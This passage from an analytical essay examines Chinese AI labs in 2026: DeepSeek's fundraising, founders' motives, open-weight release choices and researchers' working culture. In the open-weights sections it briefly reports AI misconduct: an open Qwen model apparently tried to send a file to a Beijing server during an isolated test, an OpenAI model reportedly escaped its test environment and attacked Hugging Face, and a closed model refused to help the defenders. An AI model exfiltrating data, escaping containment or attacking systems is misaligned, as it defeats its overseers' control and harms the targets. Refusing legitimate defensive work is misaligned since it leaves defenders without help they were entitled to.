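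Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself, about 40% of the round. Tencent invested 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and NetEase, JD.com and the investment firm IDG Capital 3 billion each. The state's AI fund added 1 billion. The company was valued at 367.5 billion yuan before the round, so the roughly 30 billion yuan from outsiders bought them only about 7% of it, and Liang could still fairly describe DeepSeek as his own company.

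The second round, in October, relied much more on other investors. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek raised its target at least twice, from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and then to about 100 billion, and that Liang's stake fell from 81.65% in June to 67.4%. If the company was worth about 500 billion yuan beforehand, selling about 100 billion yuan of new shares to others would have cut his stake to about 68%. He therefore probably bought few of the new shares, whereas he had taken 40% of the first round.

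Robert Lea and Jasmine Lyu, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, think the rising cost of developing and running models forced DeepSeek to seek outside capital, according to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To Raise Over $12 Billion In Tencent-Backed Funding*. Liang would probably have agreed about the cost, but he did not sound afraid of running out of cash. He told investors he would be delighted to spend the entire first round on chips within six months, and doubted he could find enough to buy. He said money in the bank earned about 2%, while a chip paid for itself in ten months.

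Liang saw no need for a large cash reserve, because DeepSeek could always bring in cash by using its chips to serve customers. This reasoning holds only up to a point, since a chip earns nothing while it is training the next model. But it shows that he was willing to take more financial risk to get more computing power, whereas a company worried about survival would keep a reserve.

The later plans fit this as well. DeepSeek is building a data centre in Inner Mongolia for at least 160,000 Huawei chips, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding*. In May Liang had estimated that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 200,000 of them. The second funding round may therefore bring DeepSeek fairly close to a scale he had said it could not afford. The mission explains why DeepSeek needed so much money, but the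 need makes it more dependent on investors, because High-Flyer, which could pay for the research of 2023, could not pay for research on this scale.

DeepSeek also began preparing to list its shares. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek preparing for IPO filing as soon as end-2026* reported in July that the company was talking to accountants and bankers. At the May meeting, an investor had asked Liang how he would balance pure research against the wishes of public shareholders. "We want it all," he replied, in the translation by Momentum Works, publisher of The Low Down. Two years earlier, Yu had described DeepSeek as the only Chinese large-model start-up that had given up wanting it all.

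He also had a practical answer. He expected hundreds of millions of dollars in business revenue that year, and thought $1 billion a year would roughly cover all of DeepSeek's costs. If technical progress stopped, he thought, the company could concentrate on selling its API, which alone would support a listed company. DeepSeek reached $1 billion in annualised revenue by September, but by then it planned to spend far more than it had in May.

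Lea and Lyu say it is not yet clear how DeepSeek will balance shareholders' demands for maximum profit against its low prices. Liang's majority stake prevents other shareholders from outvoting him, but a falling share price would still reduce the value of his employees' options. Whether he keeps to the ten-month rule after a listing will be a better test of his restraint than anything he has done so far.

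### Whether only a rich founder can afford restraint

A sceptic can accept most of these facts without being impressed by Liang's restraint, which may only reflect his wealth. He could ignore customers because his hedge fund paid for the research, while founders who had to show investors rising revenue every few months could not. On this view, DeepSeek escaped survival pressure for a few years, then began to behave more like other companies once Liang's fund could no longer cover its costs.

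Restraint also appeals to investors. It suggests that Liang is patient and won't waste money fighting ByteDance, and it makes DeepSeek's unfinished products look like a sign of discipline. Feng reports that the transcript was popular on Chinese social media, in a culture that traditionally values humility and long-term ambition. The investors at the meeting were about to put in some 30 billion yuan, so Liang had a strong incentive to tell them that restraint would increase their returns.

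But his wealth explains only why he could pay for this research. Tencent and ByteDance had far more money, and in 2023 neither set up a lab that put off products in order to study AGI. Liang bought the chips before large language models were fashionable and later put 20 billion yuan into the company. ChinaTalk finds it hard to doubt his conviction when he has staked so much of his wealth on it. The 20 billion was also an investment, and DeepSeek's valuation had risen by the autumn, but someone who mainly wanted a safe return could have found one elsewhere.

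The charge that he invented the mission for investors is weaker still. In 2023 he said that he wanted AGI and would put research before products, which made it harder to raise money. In 2024 he told Yu that DeepSeek neither subsidised its prices nor made exorbitant profits. By 2026 the same message attracted investors because DeepSeek had become famous. However, the grand theory about shares of the world's output appears only at the investor meeting, and it may well be a later justification for what he was already doing.

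Liang's example shows that a Chinese AI founder can be driven mainly by something other than survival, at least while he can pay for it. The sceptics are right that it is weak evidence about founders without a hedge fund. Since 2026, Liang's mission and the need to survive have been harder to separate as motives. At the meeting he said that business customers didn't matter much yet, but that DeepSeek might one day have to depend on them for income.

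### Losing people

Liang did take one threat very seriously, which was people leaving his team. He said that keeping the team together was DeepSeek's greatest interest, and perhaps its only one, and that money and other resources were easy to get by comparison. If nobody left, he said, DeepSeek would certainly reach AGI, and a setback would delay it by a year at most. He evidently did not think a year's delay would make the work pointless, as it might if only the first company to reach AGI could win.

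This is also survival pressure, but it comes from competition for researchers rather than customers. ByteDance or Tencent could hurt DeepSeek more by hiring twenty of its best people than by cutting their prices again. Liang worried about this before he had investors to reassure. In 2024 he told Yu that the team and its accumulated experience were DeepSeek's only real protection against competitors, since anyone could read its papers.

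It also suggests a more practical reason for much of what Liang calls restraint. Low prices please employees who want people to use their work, and publishing papers earns them respect. Free time for research attracts people who could earn more elsewhere. Liang said openly that a company can't organise talented people without a vision. He needs good researchers to reach AGI, and he needs the prospect of AGI to keep good researchers, so it is hard to say which comes first.

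The vision alone was evidently not enough to keep staff. Liang told investors that the funding round had greatly reduced the risk of losing employees, because they had received a large number of valuable options. Options in a private company are hard to value until an outsider pays for its shares, so the round would have helped to keep people even if DeepSeek had not needed the cash. Liang expected that if the longest-serving and most important employees stayed, the others would too, even with fewer options, because they had not come only for the money. A stock market listing would test this, because employees could then sell their shares and would no longer need to stay to become rich.

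## Whether the other labs share a mission, and what open models say about it

Liang believed people stayed at DeepSeek partly because they wanted to work somewhere that could reach AGI. Founders of competing labs name the same goal, so China's AI companies may share a purpose that has little to do with staying in business. That purpose could be AGI, or it could be spreading AI cheaply to everyone, which a company could do without building AGI. The labs' researchers might also see themselves as one research community and want even competitors to use their results. Open-weight models offer a way to check whether the labs have a purpose beyond business, because a company that publishes its best model gives away something it might have sold.

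### What the founders say they want

Tang Jie has wanted AGI for longer than most. At the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, he told a Chinese AI industry audience that his laboratory at Tsinghua began asking in 2019 whether machines could think "even just a little bit, like humans". According to ChinaTalk, the laboratory was then doing well internationally in knowledge graphs, which are large maps of linked facts, and in a related kind of neural network. It stopped work on both and moved everyone to large models. This was about three years before ChatGPT, when the goal was still very uncertain. Giving up successful research for it is better evidence that Tang wants AGI than his later speeches are.

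Tang has also been good at spotting ways to make money. Kevin Zhong, who worked briefly with Tang's team as a master's student, told Hindustan Times that its members "know perfectly how to monetize their work". In July 2026 Tang put research first again, at least in words. Park (2026) reports that on 11 July he sent all of Zhipu's staff a letter called *The Wave Has Arrived*, announcing a two-year programme named "Touch High". Taibo's *Zhipu completes HKD 31.4 billion placement for Tang Jie* (2026) summarises his message as saying that while the industry hurried to make money, Zhipu needed to "break through upwards". Two days later, Zhipu completed a sale of new shares that raised about $4 billion. That funding makes it much easier to put off making money, so we can't tell from the letter what Tang would have chosen without it.

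Yang Zhilin spoke at the same summit and devoted most of his talk to engineering. He explained the reason for pursuing AGI by quoting a conversation with Kimi, the model made by his company, Moonshot, to the effect that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation. That is a purpose for humanity rather than for China or Moonshot. He also said future models would need more "taste", because intelligence isn't like electricity and one model's tokens can't simply replace another's. He may well be right, and Moonshot would benefit if he were, because a company can charge more for a model that customers can't easily replace.

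Yan Junjie sounded more like an ordinary businessman when he spoke to TIME in early 2026. Asked about the "AI tigers", he laughed and said MiniMax just kept improving its model "to increase our revenue share and serve our global audience better". Yet in a letter to staff that year, he made achieving AGI the condition for taking any pay. He evidently emphasised a different purpose to each audience, and he could have been sincere in either case.

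Alibaba's executives talk about cloud computing. Jordamøn (2026) reports in *The open-source runway* that the company aims for $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, described open models on developers' own machines as complementary to models in Alibaba's cloud, because developers who try an open model at home need the cloud once they have a product to run. Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, told TIME, "I don't think about AGI a lot", and said Baidu trains models to solve problems in its applications.

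AGI is therefore a common goal among the start-ups' founders, but not across the industry. Even those who use the word mean different things by it. Tang thinks machines might become self-aware and considers this worth exploring. Lin Junyang told the AGI-Next panel that AGI is about rare problems, such as one where the user has searched everywhere and found nobody who can help. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Graylin and colleagues found that people at the labs generally defined AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and regarded it as one long-term goal among several.

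The labs agree even less about low prices. Yan wants to charge a tenth of what OpenAI does, and Liang presents low prices as part of DeepSeek's vision. But Zhipu raised its prices in April 2026 when it released a new flagship model, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* (2026). If all the labs shared a mission to spread AI cheaply, Zhipu would need a good reason to raise prices, and its large losses are a commercial one.

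### Lin Junyang and the students

Lin gave the fullest account of why a Chinese lab began to publish its models, also at AGI-Next. He said the Qwen team started publishing models on 3 August 2023 and that chance played a large part. The team had a small model with 1.8 billion parameters, which it used for experiments because it lacked the resources to run all of them on its 7-billion-parameter model. A junior colleague suggested publishing the small one. Lin couldn't see why, since it was almost unusable. The colleague explained that many master's and doctoral students had too little computing power to experiment on anything larger, and that with the small model a lot of them "would finally be able to graduate on time".

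Other users then asked for different model sizes and more languages. Phone makers found 7 billion parameters too many and 1.8 billion too few, so the team made models in between. Lin asked Korean friends why they hadn't used Qwen when building their own model, Solar, and they told him it didn't understand any Korean. He was hurt, looked into it and found the problem easy to fix. Friends in Pakistan kept urging him to add Urdu because they had no large model they could use. By the time of his talk, Qwen covered 119 languages and dialects, though African languages were still missing because the data was hard to collect.

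He said that many people in Africa still use basic phones, so anyone who wants to help all of humanity has a very long way to go. He added that "it might be better not to do it at all" if helping all of humanity isn't the goal.

Lin's story is fairly convincing, partly because he credits its best idea to someone else and admits that he didn't understand it at first. Alibaba gained from openness too. Outside developers noticed that when Qwen's image model removed a person from a picture, everything else moved slightly, a fault Lin said his team would never have thought of on its own. Jordamøn reports that by January 2026, people had downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and had built 113,000 variations on them.

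However, everybody in Lin's story needed a smaller model or another language. A student who can't afford to experiment on 7 billion parameters has no use for a flagship with 2.4 trillion. Alibaba could meet all of these needs and still sell its strongest model only as a service. It had already begun to do so in September 2025, four months before Lin spoke, when it launched Qwen3-Max without publishing the weights. Lin was an employee and may have had little say in this. His wish to help humanity explains the small Qwen models well, but Alibaba's executives evidently didn't consider it enough reason to release the largest ones.

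### Teachers, friends and competitors

The evidence for a single research community is stronger, because it includes what people did as well as what they said. Tang taught Yang at Tsinghua, developed algorithms with him and nominated him for the university's highest academic award. Yang returned after his doctorate in America and helped with Tang's research while deciding to start his own company. Two other former Tsinghua researchers founded model companies in Shanghai. One had been in the "Yao class", an elite programme that the computer scientist Andrew Yao set up in 2005.

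The labs also build on each other's designs. DeepSeek was among the first in China to adopt the "mixture of experts" design, which helped make V2 cheap to run. Hindustan Times credits DeepSeek with showing the rest of the industry that the design could improve performance at low cost. Zhipu uses DeepSeek's form of attention, and Liang has offered to help competitors reproduce his company's work.

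The rival labs are friendly in public. At AGI-Next, Zhipu hosted Moonshot's founder and senior researchers from Alibaba and Tencent as speakers. Tang said the Chinese labs were always chasing each other, and that Zhipu happened to be in front on the day it released GLM-4.5. Yao Shunyu of Tencent suggested that people in China who couldn't get Claude should learn to use Kimi or Zhipu's models instead, without mentioning Tencent's own.

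It is easier for founders to be friendly to each other when their main opponent is someone else. Tang saw himself as a competitor of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, long before most people had heard of an AI race between the two countries, and Yan says his real battle is with the technology giants. People also tend to be polite at conferences, and Zhipu was the host.

Liang was less polite in private. According to Li and Wen, he told his investors in May 2026 that the other start-ups don't say they are pursuing low costs because it isn't in their interest, since there is little to earn from a model that is cheap to use. This was unfair to at least MiniMax, as Yan had told TIME only months earlier that the company meant to compete on low costs.

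The labs also keep secrets. An open-weight release gives others the finished model but usually not the data or the full process that produced it. At Liang's investor meeting, the moderator asked everyone not to pass on figures such as the number of chips. Liang regarded the loss of staff as DeepSeek's greatest risk, and the companies most likely to hire them include the competitors he was offering to help. The labs therefore seem to form a real community when it comes to methods, but they hold back whatever they can't do without.

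### Reasons to publish, and when they would run out

Liang and Tang both claim to publish their models out of conviction, the only motive that would make open weights evidence of a mission. Founders with that motive should keep publishing their best models after they take the lead, and when money runs short, they should save or earn it in some other way. Each of the more practical reasons for publishing should lead to a different choice at some point.

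Reputation is one reason labs publish open models. Thorbecke writes in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* that publishing a model brings prestige and helps smaller labs win attention around the world. It also helps with hiring, since researchers like to see others use their work. A lab that publishes mainly for reputation has less to gain once it is famous. It would probably keep publishing papers and a few models to please its researchers, but hold back the model that could earn the most.

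Chinese labs also have a commercial reason to release open models, which is to win foreign customers. Graylin and colleagues report that text models and general assistants earn little inside China, so the labs increasingly depend on sales abroad. Many foreign companies are wary of sending their data to a Chinese service, but with an open model they can keep the data on their own machines. They also don't have to publicize that they use a Chinese model. Cursor, an American coding company valued at $29.3 billion, built its Composer 2 model partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 but confirmed this only after long speculation.

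A company with this motive should keep publishing its weights even after it takes the lead, as long as foreigners distrust Chinese services. A need for revenue would give it more reason to publish, though the company might close models meant for customers at home. Open weights don't remove all the distrust. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, mentions that in October the Canadian company Cohere said an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test.

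A lab may also publish because its model isn't good enough to sell. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, from April 2026, observes that an open model attracts attention more easily than a closed one nobody wants to pay for. Giving models away also makes it harder for American companies to charge high prices for theirs. Tang came close to admitting weakness in January, when he said Chinese labs were playing in open source to make themselves feel good. A lab that publishes out of weakness should stop once customers will pay for its model, and sooner if it is short of money.

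The last reason is encouragement from the state. Xi Jinping put openness at the centre of his speech at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. But the government has offered little money along with its praise, and party outlets often use "open source" as a metaphor for China's approach to development, without referring to AI, according to ChinaTalk. A company that published its models to please Beijing would probably stop if Beijing changed its mind. It would also have little reason to make large sacrifices for openness unless the government paid for them.

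### What the labs published in 2026

The 2026 releases are a reasonable test of what companies do when they want revenue, but a much weaker test of what a company does once it leads. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026) placed Zhipu's new model first among open models on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers, but only eleventh overall. Chinese models in general were still months behind the best American ones.

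| Date | Model | Weights | Circumstances | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Zhipu's GLM-5 | Published | Five weeks after Zhipu's stock market listing | Hugging Face |
| By April | Zhipu's GLM-5-Turbo | Closed | Zhipu had published GLM-5 weeks earlier | ChinaTalk |
| Around April | Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni | Closed | Alibaba promised to keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes" | Jordamøn |
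| April | Zhipu's GLM-5.1 | Published | Zhipu raised its prices at the same time | CnTechPost |
| June | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | Published | Four days after Washington kept foreigners from using Anthropic's top models | Park |
| July | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Published | Released just before the Shanghai conference | Graylin and colleagues |
| November | Alibaba's Qwen4-Max | Closed | Sold at $1.50 per million tokens of input and $4.50 per million of output | Stan |

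Alibaba has moved furthest from openness, though not steadily. In late July it was preparing to publish its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max, according to Cheng's *Open-source AI fuels global tech ecosystem* (2026) in the state-run China Daily. In August it was reportedly planning to release its next open-weight model under a licence that would require large commercial users to share part of the revenue they made with it, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026). In November Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max.

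Qwen4-Max was not clearly in the lead when Alibaba closed it. In Alibaba's own results, it scored 75.7 on one coding test, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, it scored 48.5, against 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1. Evidently, a company can think a model worth closing even if it isn't the best. Having somewhere to sell the model helps, and Alibaba has a large cloud business with thousands of customers. Leaders of other labs told Graylin and colleagues that they saw Alibaba's choice as a business decision rather than a technical or political one.

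Video models are even clearer evidence that labs keep models closed when people will pay for them. Graylin and colleagues call video the exception to the weak Chinese market, because consumers and businesses there pay for it. The strongest Chinese video models, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 from the short-video company Kuaishou, are both closed. Alibaba published versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its Wan video model, which together had more than 30 million downloads, but then offered versions 2.5 to 2.7 only as a paid service. More than a hundred developers backed a request for news of the 2.5 weights, but Alibaba hadn't published them by April 2026.

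ChinaTalk says the closures happened because the teams training these models need to make money. That explains why a company would want to close a model, but not which companies did so. If the fear of running out of money made companies close their models, the start-ups should have closed theirs first. But Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu all keep their flagship models closed, and none of them was in danger of failing. Zhipu published GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 despite making heavy losses.

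Survival pressure may even give a start-up a reason to publish its models. Zhipu and Moonshot have no shopping site or social network to reach customers through, and a free model advertises the paid service. Cheng reports that Zhipu's platform had over 4 million registered users by March 2026 and customers in 218 countries and regions. Zhipu's price rise in April suggests that a company can publish a model and still charge more for running it, at least for a while. Open weights therefore don't prove that a founder is free of commercial worries, though admirers of the Chinese labs sometimes treat them as proof.

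Government policy doesn't explain the differences between companies well, since Alibaba and Zhipu made opposite choices under the same government, but it may matter more in future. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models, including unreleased ones. That month, lab leaders told Graylin and colleagues that nobody in government had pressed them to close anything. Either they didn't know about the plan, or officials disagreed about it, or it was narrower than the reports suggested.

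### Does Zhipu publish because it has to?

In the transcript that Li and Wen obtained of Liang's investor meeting, he says that Zhipu also publishes its models but that its openness feels "forced", whereas DeepSeek intended to be open from the start. Another copy of the transcript blanks out the other company's name, so the identification of Zhipu depends on Li and Wen's copy. Liang offers no evidence for the contrast in either version. The comparison flattered DeepSeek, and he made it while explaining to investors what made the company special.

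The charge is still plausible. ChinaTalk says that after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, the rest of the Chinese industry spent the year trying to match its impact with open models. A lab that kept a weaker model closed would have struggled to find buyers while DeepSeek gave a better one away. Zhipu had also announced the closed GLM-5-Turbo not long before Liang spoke, which looks like a test of how much it could keep closed.

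Zhipu gives a different explanation. In an internal memo that Bloomberg saw, Tang argued that frontier AI should stay open to everyone, and that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than from technological barriers. The Next Web's *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* gives the reasoning that many independent people will find a system's faults faster than a small team working in secret. Critics usually reply that nobody can recall or repair an open model once others have downloaded it, and that anyone with a modest budget can remove its safeguards.

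An incident that summer gave Tang's argument some support. According to Graylin and colleagues, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and the defenders used GLM-5.2 because a closed American model had refused to help. But an attacker could download GLM-5.2 just as easily.

Tang wrote the memo shortly after Reuters reported that Beijing might restrict open models, so defending openness was a little awkward politically, though Xi's praise for it that month reduced the risk. Openness was also his company's route to foreign customers. Zhipu had released GLM-5.2 four days after Washington's restrictions on Anthropic, under a licence that lets anyone use and sell it, and had promised "technical access without borders". That promise was likely to appeal to customers who had just lost the best American models. Tang can believe what he wrote and also profit from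 it, and in 2026 Zhipu's actions never forced him to choose between the two on a flagship model.

Liang hasn't had to choose either. He told the investors that DeepSeek would keep publishing and that its strongest models would probably be open too, because he saw no benefit in closing them. He said ByteDance had closed its model and, as far as he could tell, gained nothing. This is a weaker commitment than his remark about Zhipu implies, since it doesn't settle what he would do if closing a model became clearly profitable.

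## What engineers and researchers inside the labs say

Founders decide what a lab publishes. The engineers who build the models seldom have to defend those decisions to investors and don't have to raise money, so they have less reason than founders to hide worries or claim a grand purpose. The evidence about them comes mostly from visitors who toured the labs in 2026 and from a few insiders.

### The visits of 2026

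The largest tour, organised by Caithrin Rintoul of SAIL Media, took a group of AI writers and researchers from the United States and Britain to Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen from 26 April to 4 May. Their hosts included DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Xiaomi. Kevin Xu estimated in *ChinAI Mood April 26 May 4 2026* (Interconnected, 2026) that the group spoke to researchers from about 85% of the leading labs. Some meetings were formal and held in large conference rooms, while others took place over pizza. Xu merged what he heard into general observations so that no lab could be identified.

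Nathan Lambert, who trains models at the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, described the tour in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. Florian Brand, who also writes for Interconnects, travelled with him. Matt White, who works for the Linux Foundation, gave an open-source organiser's view in *Eight Days in China* (2026). Afra Wang, who wrote *Mandate of AI* (2026), is the only member of the group who grew up in China. They attended many of the same meetings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reported independently.

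Another visitor met DeepSeek's heads of data and infrastructure at its unmarked building in Hangzhou and posted notes online. The visitor then deleted the notes, but the podcast host swyx pasted a copy into a public forum. In July the podcaster Nathan Labenz spent two weeks in Beijing and Shanghai, partly for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. He says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that he does not attribute what he heard to any person or institution, and that he mostly met English speakers, who are a social class of their own. Graylin and colleagues visited labs around the time of the same conference.

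China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, published by the newsletter Lingua Sinica and written by someone who joined the spring tour, warns that the hosts were doing their best to make a favourable impression. It reports that an article in The Beijing News, a Chinese newspaper, suggested the tour had proved to foreign experts that China could make real breakthroughs. The article quoted an anonymous person the group had met, who said that Chinese labs had more practical experience than the visitors and that the exchange was a good opportunity to spread Chinese models' influence overseas. The same person hoped that companies like Apple and Walmart might adopt the models.

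A researcher who hopes an influential American will recommend a model has good reason to be warm and modest, and to say nothing about beating America. That is a reason to give somewhat less weight to the visitors' praise for their hosts' humility, but not to admissions of how much the labs rely on American tools.

### Admiring and resenting America

Nearly every visitor noticed that Chinese developers write software with Anthropic's Claude, although it is officially unavailable in China. Afra Wang heard that they reach it through workarounds known as "transfer stations". One researcher told China Chatbot's writer that he trusted Western evaluators because Chinese tests of models were unreliable. Labs showed the visitors screenshots of Elon Musk or Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praising a Chinese model.

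They also envied American labs' chips. Xu writes that when the visitors told one group of researchers roughly how many GPUs OpenAI has per researcher, "their jaws literally dropped". Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

The visitors heard very little about a race between countries. Afra Wang concluded that people in Chinese AI "simply don't think about the race at all", and that almost nobody in the labs considered themselves Silicon Valley's near-equal. White found effectively no "US vs. China" mentality among engineers, and Lambert thought the harsh geopolitical talk familiar to Americans hadn't reached them. It would have been rude to tell American guests anything else, but the labs' behaviour partly supports what the visitors heard. People there were so pleased by compliments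 from American executives that they probably didn't see American labs mainly as enemies.

The notes that swyx reposted describe the DeepSeek team as content, for now, to stay about six months behind American companies with a small staff and a low profile. Asked for the highlight so far, they named R1, the model from January 2025. This attitude roughly matches the goal that Liang gave his investors, and is just as hard to reconcile with a belief that being first decides everything. However, "content" may be the visitor's word, and the notes report the views of two managers out of about 300 employees.

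An engineer at one of China's largest technology companies, whom Afra Wang calls H, expresses the clearest resentment. Wang interviewed him in 2025 for *Topology of "China AI"* and heavily restructured the conversation, so the wording may be partly hers. H reads American forums every day, and she thought he could pass for an engineer at Anthropic or Google. He objected to the belief that "all Chinese innovation relies on theft", which he said made Americans refuse to learn from real engineering work.

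He was just as critical of his own side, saying that Chinese observers gloat whenever Meta or OpenAI stumbles and badly underestimate how much talent those companies have. He also admired how people on X contradict authority figures, because China's leading AI scientists hear almost no public criticism at home.

### A year inside ByteDance

Zhang Chi is the best insider source because he gave his name and had already left ByteDance. He worked on mathematics at the company's Seed lab from early 2025 to early 2026, then became an assistant professor at Peking University. He described the lab in April 2026 on Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*.

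The pressure Zhang felt came from benchmarks, the standard tests labs use to compare their models. Each team leader was responsible for particular ones. Nobody pushed Zhang directly, but staff knew that falling well short of the best score would count against them in their evaluations. The team could trail Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as long as it wasn't too far behind. He said everyone was "benchmaxxing", or training models to score well on benchmarks, and that the good scores did not carry over to real use. Friends at other Chinese companies told him they did the same.

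Zhang's own project shows how rankings can affect research. His team was building a model to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. He thought the main purpose was publicity, since a gold medal would be "a perfect thing to brag about". The model reached silver level in 2025. The team then had to help improve the company's main models, the work became less like research, and he grew bored. By the end, he said, most of the job was cleaning data for existing training methods.

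According to White, Chinese labs pretrain mostly on English text, largely because the tests that earn a lab worldwide credibility are also in English.

None of this pressure came from a fear of bankruptcy, because ByteDance would easily have survived without a medal. A lab's obsession with rankings is therefore poor evidence that it is struggling to survive. Start-ups may well feel the pressure more sharply, since a high score helps them attract customers and investors, but Zhang's experience shows that ambitious managers and annual evaluations are enough to create it.

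### Why catching up leads to shortcuts

Zhang thought the gap with American labs was widening, and explained how this could happen even when Chinese engineers are good. People use the best models for difficult work, and their reactions help the developers of those models improve the next version. Few people trust a weaker model with anything important, so its developer learns less and stays behind.

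Slow training makes this worse. Zhang had heard a rumour that Google could complete a round of training in three months, while ByteDance needed about six. If that is right, and each round improves a model by the same amount, Google would pull ahead by one more round every six months, even if both teams were equally skilled.

A lab in this position can save time through distillation. Zhang said that an American model's answer is usually right on all but the hardest problems, and that asking for it is much quicker and cheaper than paying an expert to write one. He said many Chinese companies have become extremely good at this shortcut but have neglected their own ways of producing data. He avoided saying outright what ByteDance did, but at one point said "we" had spent too much time on distillation.

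H was defending engineering methods and Zhang was talking about training data, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. But Zhang's account makes H's complaint look incomplete. If engineers inside the labs think distillation has become a bad habit, American criticism of it is more than an excuse for losing ground.

Some labs resist the pressure to put all their compute into the next release. Xu heard that certain labs split their GPUs 3:1:1 between research, pretraining and later training, and that others give research about half of their total. Lin Junyang said in January that serving customers took most of his side's compute. The difference may be because Alibaba has far more customers than most start-ups, and the 3:1:1 split may also leave out the chips used to serve customers.

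### Long hours, and whether they are a Chinese peculiarity

Accounts of the workload conflict. Xu met a researcher who had a fever but felt obliged to look after the group for two days. Others were working through a national holiday, and he thought they probably slept on cots in the office. White visited one lab on a holiday weekend and found perhaps six engineers at their desks. He concluded that it is a myth that Chinese researchers outwork Americans, and that many arrive at 10 or 11 a.m. and leave at 7 p.m. He conceded that an empty office is weak evidence because people also work from home.

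Zhang's day at ByteDance lasted from about 10:30 in the morning to 9:30 at night. It included two hours at noon when nobody arranged meetings and many people slept, and up to an hour and a half for dinner, which left seven and a half hours of work or slightly more. He called the atmosphere relaxed, but he was on a small research team. He said the people responsible for the main models were under much greater pressure because they had to fix whatever went wrong once customers were using the models.

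These accounts are compatible if the workload rises and falls with releases. Five Chinese labs released models in the week when White flew to Beijing, so he may have seen some of them just after a rush. A Zhipu engineer told him that he spends a whole month before each launch making sure the most popular open-source software can run the new model properly from the first day. China Chatbot's writer suggested another reason to hurry, which comes from Chinese regulators rather than American competitors. The industry seemed to assume that regulators would eventually tighten control, so each company was "sprinting to do as much as possible" before then.

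### Friends, rivals and the fear of ByteDance

Engineers at several labs told the visitors that they feared ByteDance because of the popularity of its Doubao chatbot. Afra Wang writes that almost every team admitted this in some form. Like Yan Junjie at MiniMax, the engineers worried about a domestic giant with far more users than they could hope to reach. They respected DeepSeek most for its research, and White found that many labs had adopted its training methods.

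Lambert was struck by how little hostility he heard. He thought the Chinese labs were more like an ecosystem than warring tribes, whereas American researchers quickly start criticising other labs in private. A commenter on Interconnects who claimed to work at one of the labs he had visited replied that tribalism between the labs was real, and that Lambert had probably missed it because nobody wanted to show it to a visitor. The commenter's identity is unverified, but the explanation is believable, and White heard a story that supports it. Two teams at one company were working on the same problem and hid their results from each other so that they could present better numbers at the next internal demonstration.

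Researchers also change employers often. They told Lambert that the competition for talent was much like America's, and that people tend to go wherever the mood is best at the time. This may soften the rivalry between labs, since researchers could soon be working with people they now compete against. It also means a lab can fail without ruining the careers of its staff.

### Very young researchers

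Many of these researchers are students. Xu met doctoral candidates on one- or two-year internships who had the same access to data and chips as permanent staff. Their universities can't afford enough computing power for ambitious experiments, so professors lend students to the labs, which let them publish papers in return. White put the average age of the researchers he met at about 25.

Job advertisements confirm that the labs want young people. For *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) collected vacancies at six Chinese companies in June. Technical jobs there required 1.6 years' experience on average, against 5.5 at American labs. Part of that difference arises because they counted Chinese campus vacancies as requiring none. Among advertisements that state a figure, the Chinese average is 3.4 years. This is by far the largest sample of any kind here,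 but it covers what employers want, not what researchers think about AGI, competition or cooperation with Americans. The visitors don't report asking everyone they met the same questions, so their impressions can't be turned into percentages.

Their youth may explain why they seemed untroubled by money. Lambert noticed that they often shrugged off questions about business as not their problem, while everyone in the American industry seemed obsessed with fundraising and deals. A doctoral student on loan from Tsinghua can return to the university or join another lab if the company fails. The founder answers to investors and can't leave so easily, so the researchers' calm doesn't show that their companies are financially secure.

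### "AI can replace me"

The visitors kept asking what AGI meant, and researchers at different labs gave Xu the same answer, that it is when the AI can replace them. He heard no worry in it, only wonder at whether people could build a machine more capable than themselves. Afra Wang heard the same modest answer and thought it was wise caution. She argued that the safest future to describe to foreigners who might write down every word is one in which you are redundant and the technology is useful to the state.

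The identical wording suggests a stock answer, which supports her reading, though young people who follow the same accounts on X may just share a joke. Graylin and colleagues heard a similar definition in July, so the spring group wasn't the only one to hear this answer. Oddly, White reported that in eight days nobody described their work on AI agents as building tools to replace colleagues. Perhaps people joke about their own jobs but not about other people's. DeepSeek staff told their visitor that they worried more about job losses than about a hostile AI.

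Lambert first attributed the researchers' silence on larger questions to humility. On 7 May he corrected his article to say that they had grown up in a system that doesn't encourage debate about how society should change. The commenter who claimed to work at a lab complained that broader thinking there is overwhelmed by a pure engineering mindset "and also by power". That person had evidently thought hard about what building superintelligence requires, but shared those thoughts under a pseudonym rather than in a meeting.

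### How engineers and founders differ

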